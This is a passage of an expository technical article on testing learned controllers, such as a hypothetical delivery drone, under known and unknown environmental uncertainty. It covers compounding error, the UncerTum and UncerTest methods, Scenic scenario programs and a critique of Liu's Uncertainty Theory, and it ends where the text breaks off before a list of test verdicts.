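# Testing learned controllers under known and newly discovered environmental uncertainty

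## Learned controllers and the uncertainty around them

A controller is the part of a machine or program that decides what to do next. In a household thermostat, it is a written rule that turns on the heating below a set temperature. A learned controller is instead trained to choose actions, usually by adjusting the parameters of a neural network until its actions resemble demonstrations or earn a high score. The driving software of a robotaxi is a learned controller, and so is a language model that operates a computer by clicking and typing. A controller's environment here means everything outside it that affects how its actions turn out. Examples include ice and other drivers for the robotaxi, and web pages and files for the language model.

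Testers want to know how such a system will behave as its environment varies. They can list some of the variation before a test but discover the rest later, sometimes through an accident. Many of the methods for describing known variation and testing systems under it come from work on cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software senses and moves physical things. Many of those machines ran on hand-written control rules, so results about them may not hold for a trained controller.

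A hypothetical delivery drone carries parcels to customers' gardens and lands on a marked pad. A neural network trained on landings by human pilots receives data from a camera, motion sensors and a satellite receiver, and issues thrust commands many times a second. The drone's testers know that gusts will push it about and that the satellite signal sometimes drops out between tall buildings, so they have included both conditions in their test model, the explicit description of expected behaviour and environmental variation from which they derive tests. Nobody has considered that the drone will also encounter wet pads that reflect low sun into the camera and wash out the marking.

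Loss of positioning is a realistic worry. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where satellite positioning does not work. The engineers had to ensure that a drone could retrace its path and land after a failure.

### Errors in a closed loop

The drone acts on what it observes, and each action partly determines what it observes next. Control engineers write this loop as $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$, where $x_t$ is the present state (position, speed, tilt), $u_t$ is the action the controller chose, $x_{t+1}$ is the state at the next moment, and $f$ stands for the physics of drone and air. If the drone drifts half a metre to the left, its camera will view the pad from an angle that may never have occurred in the pilots' landings.

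Suppose a drone's controller adds a new error of 1 cm at every step, and the loop multiplies the existing error by a factor $a$, so that $e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + 1$. With $a = 0.9$, the loop shrinks old errors and the total never exceeds 10 cm. With $a = 1.05$, the total after 100 steps is about 26 metres. A test that feeds the controller stored camera images and compares each response with a pilot's response measures only the 1 cm error. It would give the same result for both drones, because it doesn't carry the error from one step into the next.

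Researchers call this growth compounding error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the observation to Pomerleau's 1988 work on imitation learning, the training of a controller from an expert's demonstrations. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that compounding error can be severe even in systems where a disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both when the system runs alone and when the expert controls it. In some of these systems, if a smooth, deterministic controller learns only from demonstrations, its error in operation must exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

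The argument uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each expert's behaviour stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate either expert poorly, while a learner that imitates well destabilises one of the two. In the simulation accompanying the proof, a controller that did nothing ended up with less error than every learned controller tested.

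This is a worst case, and it can be avoided. Where actions are discrete, as when a language model picks its next word, the growth is at most polynomial according to earlier theory. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also prevent exponential growth, and committing to several actions at a time helped in the simulation. Another remedy, DAgger, requires an expert to be available during training. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains, the trainers let the learned controller run, ask the expert for the correct action in each situation it reached, and retrain it on the answers. A tester can also let the controller run until its own mistakes lead it into difficult situations before judging it.

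*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores for seven learned driving planners on two kinds of benchmark. In an open-loop benchmark, the planner proposes a path through a recorded scene and is scored on how far that path lies from the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop benchmark, the planner drives a simulated car over whole routes among traffic that reacts to it. The planner with the smallest distance error had the second-worst driving score, and the planner with the best driving score ranked fourth on distance error. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance error and driving score, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with a better driving score. The seven pairs of scores it prints give a correlation of about −0.14. With so few planners, neither correlation differs reliably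 from zero.

A better scoring method for recorded scenes brings the results much closer to those of closed-loop tests. The NAVSIM benchmark checks a four-second path for collisions, leaving the road and progress, and its ranking of eight planners nearly matched the closed-loop ranking, with a correlation of 0.90. One exception was SafeDrive, which came third on the recordings but fifth in closed loop, where its caution led to penalties for slow driving and timeouts. The sample is small, and its scores were gathered from other people's papers. Wang and colleagues suggest compounding errors only as a possible explanation for the remaining disagreement. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that tests on recordings often penalise valid manoeuvres that differ from the human's, and that recorded traffic does not respond. Fixed-input tests are cheap and repeatable, so they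 are useful for weeding out bad versions of the drone's software early, but the remaining versions still have to be tested by landing the drone.

### Inherent, reducible and unlisted

Some uncertainty remains no matter how much we study it. The drone's testers can't predict the moment of the next gust, however much weather data they collect. Engineers call this inherent variation aleatoric (or aleatory) uncertainty. They use the term epistemic for uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, which evidence can reduce.

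A calculation by Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, shows why it is useful to separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. A structure fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. If strength is normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and load is normally distributed with mean 20 and standard deviation 4, the probability of failure is 2.7 in 1,000. That figure covers only the inherent variation and assumes that all four parameters are right. If the mean load were really 23, the probability would be 6.1 in 1,000. An engineer who reports only the first figure leaves out the uncertainty about the parameters, which more measurement could have reduced.

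The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on whose definition is used. Li and colleagues treat aleatoric uncertainty as a property of the structure itself. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, take a more pragmatic view: an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, and aleatoric if not. This view suits controllers that can gather information while they operate. For example, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when a language-model agent receives a vague instruction, its uncertainty counts as irreducible at the moment it must act, but as reducible if it may ask the user a question. Definitions in this literature conflict often enough that *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) urges researchers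 to state exactly which one they mean.

Another uncertainty is whether the testers have listed every relevant condition. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, call this ontological uncertainty and illustrate it with a model of two planets orbiting each other. Better data on how each planet's mass is distributed would improve the model's predictions. But if there is a third planet, the predictions will fail however good the data, until someone adds it to the model. The two-planet calculation would not reveal the third planet. As Fauriat (2026) also argues in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, error bars do not account for conditions missing from the model.

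Testers can usefully distinguish between known and unknown uncertainty. Known uncertainty is variation they have identified and can describe before a test, even if they cannot predict which outcome will occur. Unknown uncertainty is variation missing from the test model, and it becomes newly discovered uncertainty once someone observes it.

These divisions cut across each other, as the gust over the landing pad shows. Its timing is inherently uncertain, but the testers also don't know how often strong gusts strike this particular garden, which a season of wind readings would help them estimate. They thus have an epistemic uncertainty about an aleatoric one, as Li and colleagues observe of wind loads on buildings. The gust is a known uncertainty however poor the wind data. Glare from the wet pad also involves both kinds of uncertainty, since sun and puddles vary by the day and nobody has measured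 how much glare the network tolerates. But glare is an unknown uncertainty, and more wind readings would not change that.

### What training changes for the tester

A tester can read the code of a conventional landing program. One line might make the drone hover when the satellite signal drops, and the tester can write a test for that line and any threshold in it. A neural network spreads the same behaviour over many parameters, so no single parameter is the rule for a lost signal. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a compromise between symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and are often more transparent and easier to verify, and machine learning, which typically scales better.

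The lack of a written rule also makes it harder to define a fault. Established safety engineering looks for malfunctions, in which a component departs from its specified function, but Gansch and Adee consider a complete specification infeasible for complex autonomous systems. In the glare case, the drone lands in the flower bed even though the camera records the light correctly and the network computes its output correctly from its parameters. Engineers looking for a broken part would find none.

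When engineers change written code, they can compare the old and new text and make a fair guess at which behaviour the change affects. Retraining a learned controller can shift many parameters at once. A version with extra practice in gusty landings may handle wind better and calm approaches slightly worse, and comparing the old and new parameters will not reveal this. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and after each update the testers have to decide how much to repeat. Running only the hardest cases is not enough, since *Gimitest* (2026) reports over 100 instances in which a trained controller balanced a pole on a cart from a difficult start but failed from an easier one.

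### U-Test and the literature since

Much of the vocabulary for testing under known and unknown uncertainty comes from U-Test, a European research project. According to Simula's *U-Test* page, the project ran from January 2015 to December 2017, with Shaukat Ali of the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway as technical leader. In *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems under Uncertainty*, Ali (2017) put the EU's contribution at about 3.7 million euros.

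CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists four objectives for the project. The partners would classify the uncertainties of cyber-physical systems, build a framework for modelling them, use search algorithms to evolve those models towards realistic unknown uncertainty, and generate affordable tests from the results. The framework came to include what an expert believes about the system and how firmly. At the start, Ali and Yue (2015) hoped in *U-test* that a system meeting the unexpected would keep working, perhaps at reduced quality, rather than fail completely. They defined unknown uncertainty as a state of the system that can be determined only at runtime. This is slightly different from uncertainty that is missing from the test model, because testers may know that pads get wet and still leave glare out of the model.

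The project's trial systems were GeoSports, a Swedish system that tracks the location of devices, and an automated warehouse from the Spanish company ULMA Handling Systems. Ali, Yue and Zhang (2016), in *Tackling Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems with Automated Testing*, mention no trained controller in either. Their tests of GeoSports found 98 wrong device locations. The testers had deliberately introduced one indeterminacy source, a condition that makes an outcome uncertain, and it caused 80 of the errors. The team had not yet found the causes of the other 18. Tests built around known uncertainty can therefore also reveal unknown uncertainty, if someone investigates the failures that the model does not explain.

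In *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) surveyed 186 studies from 2015 to 2026 and found environmental uncertainty, such as weather, obstacles and traffic, in 53 of them, or 28.5% (other passages of the survey count 54 or 55). In 28 of the 53, it appeared together with uncertainty about safety, specification or testing, the survey's largest category at 89 studies.

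These shares depend heavily on where Khan and colleagues searched. They kept papers from a fixed list of venues, mostly in software engineering, and the filter on venue and year removed 2,517 of the 2,726 records from their main database. Two journals supplied 103 of the 186 studies. The list omits the large machine-learning and robotics conferences, where much of the work on learned controllers appears. A single author coded the studies for each research question, though the whole team later checked the categories. The survey also pools conventional systems with learning-enabled ones, so the 53 studies don't show how often researchers test a learned controller against a varying environment. Uncertainty about data, which includes inputs unlike those in a network's training set, appeared in 24 studies.

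## Writing known uncertainty into a test model

The drone's testers know that gusts and lost satellite signals will disturb its landings. Before they can test for either, they have to write down how strong a gust is, what the drone may do when one strikes, and how sure they are of that response. U-Test produced a notation for such descriptions, called UncerTum, which extends UML, a standard language for diagramming the parts and behaviour of a software system. Researchers at Simula developed UncerTum and applied it to conventional systems. But an UncerTum model covers only what a tester can do to a system and observe from outside, so a tester could also write one for a neural network.

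### From a condition to an entry in the model

The drone's testers begin by listing conditions, which they can draw from weather records, maps and conversations with the pilots. UncerTum's guidelines divide a system into application software, infrastructure such as sensors and networks, and the integration of the two. A wrong delivery address would go under application, a lost satellite signal under infrastructure, and a position message that reaches the landing software too late under integration.

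The testers need to name the indeterminacy source itself, such as a gust of unknown strength in the last few metres. "Bad weather" is a poor entry for this list because nobody can switch it on or check afterwards whether it was present.

A simpler case comes from SafeHome, a home-security system used as a running example in *Uncertainty-wise Test Case Generation and Minimization for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Zhang, Ali and Yue. A resident presses a button to start the monitoring, and the button may be broken. The model has a condition that checks the button's state and an operation that makes sure the button works just before the test presses it. For the drone, the equivalents would be a wind sensor beside the pad and a large fan, or a simulator's wind setting.

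Next, the testers write down every outcome they can foresee. When a gust strikes, the drone may land anyway, or it may climb and wait. Both are acceptable, but a model that included only the landing would classify the climb as unexpected. The testers then give each outcome a measure of how likely it is and name the person or group who holds that belief, which UncerTum calls the belief agent.

*An Integrated Modeling Framework to Facilitate Model-Based Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Ali and colleagues, 2016) contains one complete entry, for SafeHome's move from normal monitoring to a detected intrusion. The belief agent, a software engineer, rates the move "very likely" on a seven-point scale. The entry lists the sensor's notification as the source and the activated alarm as the effect. It gives no evidence for the rating, which UncerTum permits because its evidence field is optional.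 The drone's testers would do better to make the field compulsory, so that others can check the basis for each rating, such as "chief pilot, after watching 20 landings in gusts".

The numbers in an entry are also easy to mix up. A gust may strike in 10% of landings, the drone may land successfully in 90% of those cases, and the chief pilot may be only moderately sure of the 90%. UncerTum has separate fields for the source, the outcome and the belief as a whole. The separation matters in SafeHome, where the modellers gave a measure of 0.98 to the monitoring starting. If the missing 0.02 stands for broken buttons, the 0.98 does not apply to a test that first makes sure the button works.

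### A belief state machine for the landing

A state machine is a diagram of the states a system can be in and the transitions between them, each triggered by an event. In an ordinary state machine for testing, pressing SafeHome's button in the Idle state leads to the Monitoring state. A belief state machine also includes a transition for when monitoring does not start, and it attaches a measure and any known indeterminacy source to each alternative. *Uncertainty-Aware Test Prioritization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "uncertainty space" for the set of alternatives with the same starting state and event.

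Every state has an invariant, a condition that must hold while the system is in that state. UncerTum's modellers write invariants in OCL, a formal language for constraints on UML diagrams. In the 2016 report, the invariant for SafeHome's detected-intrusion state requires all sensors to be active and exactly one of them to report an intrusion. If an intruder set off two sensors, the invariant would be false. The formal condition lets a reader notice this case and ask whether the modellers intended it, which the phrase "an intrusion is detected" would not.

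A small machine for the drone needs four states. The drone is Approaching while it is more than 15 m up. It is Descending when it is below 15 m, sinking, and within 1 m of the vertical line above the pad. It is Holding when it hovers between 10 and 15 m. It has Landed when its motors are off and its centre is within 30 cm of the centre of the pad. The testers allow 20 seconds for each transition and write down the following beliefs, with invented numbers:

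| State | Event | Next state | Measure | Belief agent and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | Satellite signal drops out | Descending, guided by camera | 0.8 | Navigation engineer, from memory of earlier flights |
| Approaching | Satellite signal drops out | Holding | 0.2 | Same |
| Descending | Gust of 8 to 12 m/s | Landed | 0.9 | Chief pilot, after watching 20 landings |
| Descending | Gust of 8 to 12 m/s | Holding | 0.1 | Same |

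The table contains two uncertainty spaces, one for the lost signal and one for the gust. A route through the machine, such as Approaching, Descending, Landed, can later serve as a test. If the drone comes down in the flower bed, it reaches neither of the states that the model allows after a gust, so the testers know that the model is missing something.

The testers define these states from height, speed and position, not from anything inside the neural network, so they can keep the diagram when the engineers retrain the network. But they can't assume the measures still hold, because the chief pilot's 0.9, like a test result, applies only to the version the pilot watched.

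### Ranges, distributions and dependencies

In the table, gusts of 8 m/s and 12 m/s are the same event, although a drone that copes with the weaker gust may crash in the stronger one. UncerTum's developers acknowledge that it cannot model continuous behaviour in detail. To describe wind, light and position properly, testers need to specify which values can occur, how often each should occur in the tests, and which values occur together.

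A range such as 0 to 12 m/s meets only the first of these needs. A distribution also specifies how often each value occurs, and the right distribution depends on the purpose of the test. If one landing in a hundred meets a gust above 8 m/s, 1,000 simulated landings that follow the real weather will include only about ten such landings. Testers could choose every speed equally often to get far more strong gusts, but the share of successful landings would no longer estimate the drone's success rate in service. A dependency describes how values are related, for example that strong gusts mostly come on windy days, or that the height of the sun follows from the date and time.

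Scenario languages let testers write all this as a short program. The best known is probably Scenic, which *Scenic* (2018) introduced for testing perception systems, especially those based on machine learning. A Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes, each of which is one concrete arrangement of objects and conditions. From a program of about 20 lines describing bumper-to-bumper traffic, the computer can generate any number of different traffic jams. For the drone's wind and satellite signal, four lines in Scenic's style are enough:

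```
mean_wind = Range(0, 10)
gust = mean_wind * Range(1.2, 1.8)
signal_lost = Discrete({True: 0.1, False: 0.9})
require gust <= 12
```

The first line picks a mean wind speed between 0 and 10 m/s, with all values equally likely. The second makes each gust 1.2 to 1.8 times as strong as the mean wind, so strong gusts occur in windy scenes. The third cuts the satellite signal in a tenth of the scenes, whatever the wind. The last line is a hard constraint, which every scene must satisfy. Scenic also has soft constraints, which need to hold only in a stated share of scenes.

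The hard constraint also changes the distribution of the mean wind. With a mean wind below about 6.7 m/s, no gust can exceed 12 m/s, so the constraint has no effect. At 8 m/s it rules out half of the possible gusts, and at 10 m/s practically all of them. The tests will contain fewer windy days than the first line alone would produce. This is correct if the operator grounds the drone whenever gusts exceed 12 m/s. If the testers chose 12 m/s because the simulator's wind model stops there, they have unintentionally removed dangerous weather from the tests.

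The first version of Scenic described a single moment. The version in *Scenic* (2020) also describes how the objects in a scene behave over time. A closed-loop test needs this because a gust has to arrive at some point in the descent, and another drone in the area has to keep moving. In the case study in both papers, the researchers used Scenic to generate images for a neural network that detects cars, and improved its performance beyond what the best existing synthetic data methods achieved. The network did not control anything, so the result does not show how well scenario programs expose the failures of a learned controller.

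A scenario program can also serve as a search query. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) uses Scenic descriptions of static scenes to find matching scenes in labelled real-world recordings. The drone's testers could look for real landings that resemble a simulated failure and check whether the network also performed poorly there. Such a search can only use labelled features, so it can't pick out wet pads if puddles aren't labelled.

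### Intervals, probabilities and belief degrees

UncerTum's libraries offer modellers a choice of measures, including verbal scales, intervals, probabilities and fuzzy sets. An interval requires the modeller to assume the least. In one SafeHome example, the modellers assign a belief of 97% and a plausibility of 99% to a sensor detecting an intrusion. The belief is how far the evidence supports detection, and the plausibility is how far the evidence leaves it possible. However, intervals soon become too wide to be useful when combined. If each of four independent steps succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.95, all four succeed with a probability between 0.13 and 0.81.

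A probability is easiest to defend when it rests on counts. If flight logs showed that the drone had continued its descent in 24 of 30 signal losses, the estimate would be 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.63 to 0.90. A new system may have no logs. The industrial partners of Zhang, Ali and Yue had no frequencies, but they could say how strongly they believed that something would happen. The researchers therefore calculated with belief degrees under Uncertainty Theory, which Baoding Liu founded in 2007.

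Liu (2014), in *Uncertainty Theory*, builds it on four axioms. They concern a function $\mathcal{M}$ that assigns a belief degree to every event $\Lambda$ in a set $\Gamma$ of all possible outcomes:

1. Normality: $\mathcal{M}\{\Gamma\} = 1$. It is certain that one of the possible outcomes will occur.
2. Duality: $\mathcal{M}\{\Lambda\} + \mathcal{M}\{\Lambda^c\} = 1$, where $\Lambda^c$ means that $\Lambda$ does not occur. Someone who believes to degree 0.9 that the drone will land must believe to degree 0.1 that it won't.
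3. Subadditivity: $\mathcal{M}\{\bigcup_i \Lambda_i\} \le \sum_i \mathcal{M}\{\Lambda_i\}$. The belief that at least one of several events will occur cannot exceed the sum of the separate beliefs.
4. Product: $\mathcal{M}\{\prod_k \Lambda_k\} = \min_k \mathcal{M}_k\{\Lambda_k\}$. When events come from separate uncertainty spaces, the belief that all of them will occur equals the weakest of the separate beliefs.

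Probability satisfies the first three axioms, but it is stricter than the third, because the probability that one of several mutually exclusive outcomes occurs must equal the sum of their probabilities. Suppose the drone can land, hold or fly home, and an expert gives these outcomes belief degrees of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. They sum to 1.1, which is allowed in Uncertainty Theory but not in probability. By duality, the belief degree that the drone will land or hold is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, less than the 0.9 that addition would give. With only two outcomes, as in each half of the drone's table, duality makes the belief degrees sum to 1, as probabilities do.

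The product axiom makes the larger practical difference. Suppose a drone loses its signal while trying to land and later meets a gust. The testers believe to degree 0.8 that it will get past the first problem and to degree 0.9 that it will get past the second. If they treat these as independent probabilities, the chance that the drone lands is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Under Liu's minimum rule, their degree of belief that it lands is 0.8.

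In the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues calculate both figures for a SafeHome route with three uncertain steps. The product is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.96, and the minimum is 0.98. The gap grows with the length of the route. Over 20 steps at 0.98 each, the product falls to 0.67, while the minimum stays at 0.98.

### The dispute over the minimum rule

Liu defends the minimum rule with a thought experiment about a 90-ton truck crossing 50 bridges. In reality, every bridge can carry between 95 and 110 tons, so the truck is certain to get across. Nobody may test a bridge to destruction, so an engineer estimates that each one can carry between 80 and 120 tons. If belief rises evenly across that range, the engineer is 75% sure of each bridge. Multiplying 0.75 by itself 50 times gives the truck less than a one in a million chance of crossing them all, even though it is certain to succeed. The minimum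 rule gives 0.75, which is too low but much closer to the truth.

The thought experiment depends on multiplying the 50 beliefs, which is valid only if they are independent, and they clearly aren't. The engineer has made the same cautious guess about all the bridges, so if it is too low for one, it is probably too low for the others. If the engineer thought that all 50 bridges had the same unknown strength, ordinary probability would also give 0.75. But if the strengths really did vary independently between 80 and 120 tons, the truck would almost certainly fall, and the minimum rule would still give 0.75.

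Probability theory can also handle beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9 when nobody knows how they are related. The chance that the drone overcomes both problems is lowest, at 0.7, if the two failures never coincide. It is highest, at 0.8, if the drone fails in the gust only on landings where it would also fail at the signal loss. The minimum rule always gives the highest probability that the two beliefs allow, so a tester who uses it as a forecast is choosing the most optimistic figure.

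The result also can't be read as a frequency. If 0.8 and 0.9 were the success rates for two independent problems, about 720 of 1,000 drones facing both would land, not 800. Liu accepts this. He considers probability theory the only legitimate method when there are enough samples, and Uncertainty Theory a method for cases where there are only beliefs. *Uncertainty measures* (2021), an overview of theories in this field, notes that Liu added the product axiom well after founding the theory, and calls his way of extending the measure to every combination of events "rather cumbersome and unjustified".

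Critics can also object that such numbers make guesswork look precise. The chief pilot probably can't tell a belief of 0.87 from one of 0.92, but the model will calculate with whichever number the pilot gives. Zhang, Ali and Yue reply that test design starts before anyone has enough data for frequencies, so experts are the only source. This is a good reason to ask experts, but it does not settle how to combine their answers. Statisticians have long used subjective probabilities, which also express expert beliefs and need no frequencies, but which obey the ordinary rules of probability.

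Supporters of Uncertainty Theory therefore also need to argue that beliefs should not obey those rules. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Belief reliability*, question calculating with subjective numbers as if they were frequencies. The traditional answer is that someone whose beliefs break the rules can be made to lose money. Suppose A and B cannot both happen, and an expert will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if they win, at 30 cents for A, 40 cents for B and 60 cents for "A or B". Anyone can buy the "A or B" ticket from the expert, sell the expert the other two and make a guaranteed profit of 10 cents. Liu replies that an expert is like a bookmaker, who only sells, so nobody can exploit the 60-cent price and beliefs don't have to add up.

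Liu's comparison, if we accept it, explains the minimum rule quite well. A bookmaker who does not know how two events are related is safest charging the highest price the combined ticket could be worth, which is 80 cents for the drone. For a tester deciding whether the drone is safe, however, the cautious estimate of success is the lowest one, 0.7. UncerTum's developers use the combined number partly to choose which tests to run, and for that purpose the ranking matters more than the exact value. But they also interpret a result of 0.8 as 80% confidence that a test will pass, which needs more support than the product axiom provides.

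For the drone, it would be best to store the two beliefs separately, mark them as expert judgements, and report a range of 0.7 to 0.8 for the combination. The testers can replace the judgements with frequencies once there are enough flights.

### What the UncerTum evaluation measured

UncerTum's developers tried the notation on four systems: GeoSports, the automated warehouse, a Cisco videoconferencing system, and SafeHome. They report no trained controller in any of the four. For GeoSports and the warehouse, the industrial partners supplied the requirements and checked the models, partly in two- or three-day workshops.

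On average, 16.25% of the model elements needed UncerTum's additional notation. Adding it took an average of 18.5% of the total modelling time, ranging from 14% for the warehouse to 23% for the videoconferencing system. This increased modelling time by about 23% on average over ordinary modelling. SafeHome took 27 hours of ordinary UML modelling and another 8 hours for the uncertainty notation, an increase of 30%.

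A single doctoral student, who had helped develop the notation, did the timed modelling. An engineer at a drone company would have to learn the notation first and might need far longer. The developers had no comparable method to measure it against and left controlled experiments with other modellers for later. The hours also exclude the most uncertain part of the job for a new system, finding out what the conditions are.

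The developers then ran the models as programs, with random inputs, and found 264 problems. Most were omissions, but some were states that a model could never reach or signals that one part sent and another never received. They fixed these before generating any tests, since tests from a faulty model would have been wrong too. Finding these mistakes by running the models is less work than finding them on a test site. It shows whether a model is consistent and does what its author intended, but not whether the author's 0.98 is close to the real frequency.

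The developers also conclude that UncerTum is sufficiently complete, because they could model every uncertainty they had identified in the four systems. This is evidence of how much the notation can express, but even a perfectly expressive notation would have left glare out of the drone model, because nobody had thought of it.

### Common errors in test models

It is easy to assume independence wrongly, because people often do so without deciding to. In the Scenic program above, the signal fails in a tenth of the scenes whatever the wind. But tall buildings can both block satellite signals and funnel the wind. Suppose that a fifth of the gardens lie between tall buildings, that half of the landings there meet a strong gust, that half lose the signal, and that neither problem occurs anywhere else. Each problem then affects 10% of all landings. If the two were independent across all landings,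 they would occur together in 10 of every 1,000. Even if they are independent within the built-up gardens, the true number is 50. The program can model this common cause by choosing the type of garden first, then choosing the wind and the signal with probabilities that depend on it.

Belief state machines have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues always treat uncertainties from different uncertainty spaces as independent, and two steps belong to different spaces if they start from different states or events. Yet a single failing sensor can affect both steps. The independence theorem follows from how the theory constructs its product measure, so it isn't evidence that sensors fail independently. Someone who knows the machine has to check which sources of uncertainty could fail together.

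Another error is to copy the ranges from the training data instead of taking them from the operating domain, the conditions in which the operator will allow the drone to fly. If the pilots demonstrated landings only in gusts below 8 m/s and the engineers reused that range for the tests, the drone's table would lose its rows for gusts of 8 to 12 m/s, conditions in which the network was not trained. Scenario languages make this error more likely in one respect, since the same program can generate both training and test data, and anything its author left out will then be missing from both.

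Testers also leave out conditions because their simulator cannot produce them. The drone's testers may know that raindrops on the lens blur the picture but never write this down if the simulator has no rain. Suppose that the drone lands successfully in 99% of simulated flights, and that 8% of real flights take place in rain. If the simulation is otherwise perfect, the success rate across all real flights could be anywhere between 91% and 99%. UncerTum lets a modeller describe an indeterminacy source in plain text, without an operation to switch it on. The testers can therefore list the raindrops, mark them as impossible to simulate, and plan some landings with a wet lens.

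## Deriving tests from the model and judging their results

The drone's testers now have a diagram of the landing and a table of beliefs, but no tests they can run. UncerTest, the companion method to UncerTum, derives tests from such a model. It lists paths through the belief state machine, selects some of them, adds steps that bring about the uncertain conditions, and compares each outcome with what the model allows. Zhang and colleagues tried it on GeoSports and the automated warehouse. They did not set out to test learned controllers, but UncerTest, like UncerTum, works from outside the system, so testers could apply most of it to a neural network.

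### Two rules for choosing paths

Each test follows one path from the machine's starting state to a final state. The drone's machine needs one more transition before it has useful paths. Once the air is calm, a drone in Holding returns to Descending.

UncerTest's first coverage rule requires the tests to include every loop-free path, meaning every path that uses no state or transition twice. The drone has two such paths. It can go from Approaching through Descending to Landed, or it can hold first and then descend and land. The rule would never test a drone that breaks off its descent in a gust, because that drone has to enter Descending a second time before it can land. The chief pilot expects drones to break off a tenth of gusty descents.

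Under the second rule, the tests include every path up to a set length, with loops allowed. With a limit of five transitions, the drone has four paths, two of which include the broken-off descent.

A machine with several loops has far more. For one warehouse use case, the loop-free rule gave 20 tests and the length rule gave 420. For GeoSports, the counts were 5 and 1,799. The five loop-free tests covered only 71% of the GeoSports transitions and 83% of its modelled uncertainties, whereas the length rule covered every transition and modelled uncertainty in all the use cases. But running all 4,148 length-limited tests for the five use cases once would take just over eight days, based on the run times in the 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues.

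A path also needs concrete inputs before a computer can run it. UncerTest uses a solver to find values that satisfy the model's OCL constraints, but someone has to write the code that connects "press the button" to the real system's interface. For the drone, the solver might turn "gust of 8 to 12 m/s" into a single gust of 9 m/s. The tests could then cover every transition in the diagram without trying 12 m/s, so full coverage of the diagram is weak evidence that the tests cover the range of conditions. Finding the dangerous values within a range requires a separate search.

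### Reducing the set

The developers treat the choice of tests as a search with three objectives. Two never change: the selection should contain as few tests as possible, and it should cover as many of the machine's transitions as possible. The third is one of four uncertainty objectives:

- **Number of uncertainties.** A test with $n$ uncertain steps scores $n/(n+1)$, and the search maximises the average score. One uncertain step scores 0.5 and nine score 0.9, so this objective favours long paths.
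- **Uncertainty spaces.** The search maximises the share of the model's uncertainty spaces that the selection covers. Testing either response to a gust is enough to cover the gust.
- **Belief degree.** Each path has the belief degree of its weakest step, under Liu's minimum rule, and the search maximises the average.
- **Unique uncertainties.** The search maximises the share of distinct uncertain transitions that the selection covers, so both responses to a gust count.

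With 420 tests there are about $10^{126}$ possible selections, far too many to try. A typical search algorithm starts with 100 random selections, combines the better ones, adds or drops a few tests at random, and repeats. In the experiment each search stopped after scoring 25,000 selections.

The search rejects a selection of tests only if another is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. Suppose one selection has 20 tests and covers 90% of the transitions, and another has 30 tests and covers all of them. If they score equally on uncertainty, the search keeps both, because the first has fewer tests and the second covers more transitions. The testers therefore receive several selections with different trade-offs and have to choose one.

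The drone's path with the broken-off descent has a belief degree of 0.1. Including it lowers the average, so a search guided by the belief-degree objective will tend to leave it out. Zhang and colleagues prefer high values because a test of an unlikely outcome will often end without that outcome, and because a high value usually marks the behaviour that the system is supposed to show. These are good reasons if the aim is to watch modelled outcomes occur, but they are weak for a safety test because the unlikely outcome may be the dangerous one.

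### Bringing about the uncertain condition

A gust usually won't occur by chance during a test, so UncerTest inserts an operation that triggers the indeterminacy source. The testers configure this operation in three ways.

Testers first decide which of a source's conditions to trigger: all of them, a random choice, or the ones they name. They then decide where in the path to trigger them, which can be immediately before the uncertain step, anywhere earlier, at a random point, or at a position marked in the model. Finally, they decide how often: always, never, at random, or according to a distribution they specify. For GeoSports, the testers put up signal shielding at one position so that a device moving there might lose contact.

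Every test in the experiment always applied the named conditions immediately before the step, as in the SafeHome example, which makes sure the button works just before each press. These settings make the uncertain outcome more likely to appear, but they can't show that the source caused it. If the drone breaks off 20 descents in 20 gusts, the gusts are the likely cause only if it seldom breaks off in still air. The drone's testers should therefore run the same paths with the source set to "never". Zhang and colleagues left comparing different configurations for later work.

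Testing combinations of uncertainty sources takes much more work, because ten sources that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations. Zhang, Yue and Arcuri (2026), in *Fuzzing Microservices in Face of Intrinsic Uncertainties*, describe the same problem in online platforms built from thousands of small cooperating programs, some of which now contain language models. If 3,000 programs can each be normal or abnormal, there are $2^{3000}$ combinations. They propose applying uncertainty-driven testing to these platforms but have not yet fully implemented the framework.

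The large fan beside the pad will appear in the drone's camera image, and a learned controller may respond to the sight of the fan instead of the wind. The testers can check for this with a few landings beside a fan that is switched off.

### Seven verdicts

An ordinary test passes or fails. At each uncertain step, UncerTest instead checks whether the system reached the expected state, whether it reached a modelled alternative, and whether the named source was present. The answers lead to one of seven verdicts. For SafeHome's alarm button, where the expected outcome is that monitoring starts and the named condition is a normal (working) button, they are:

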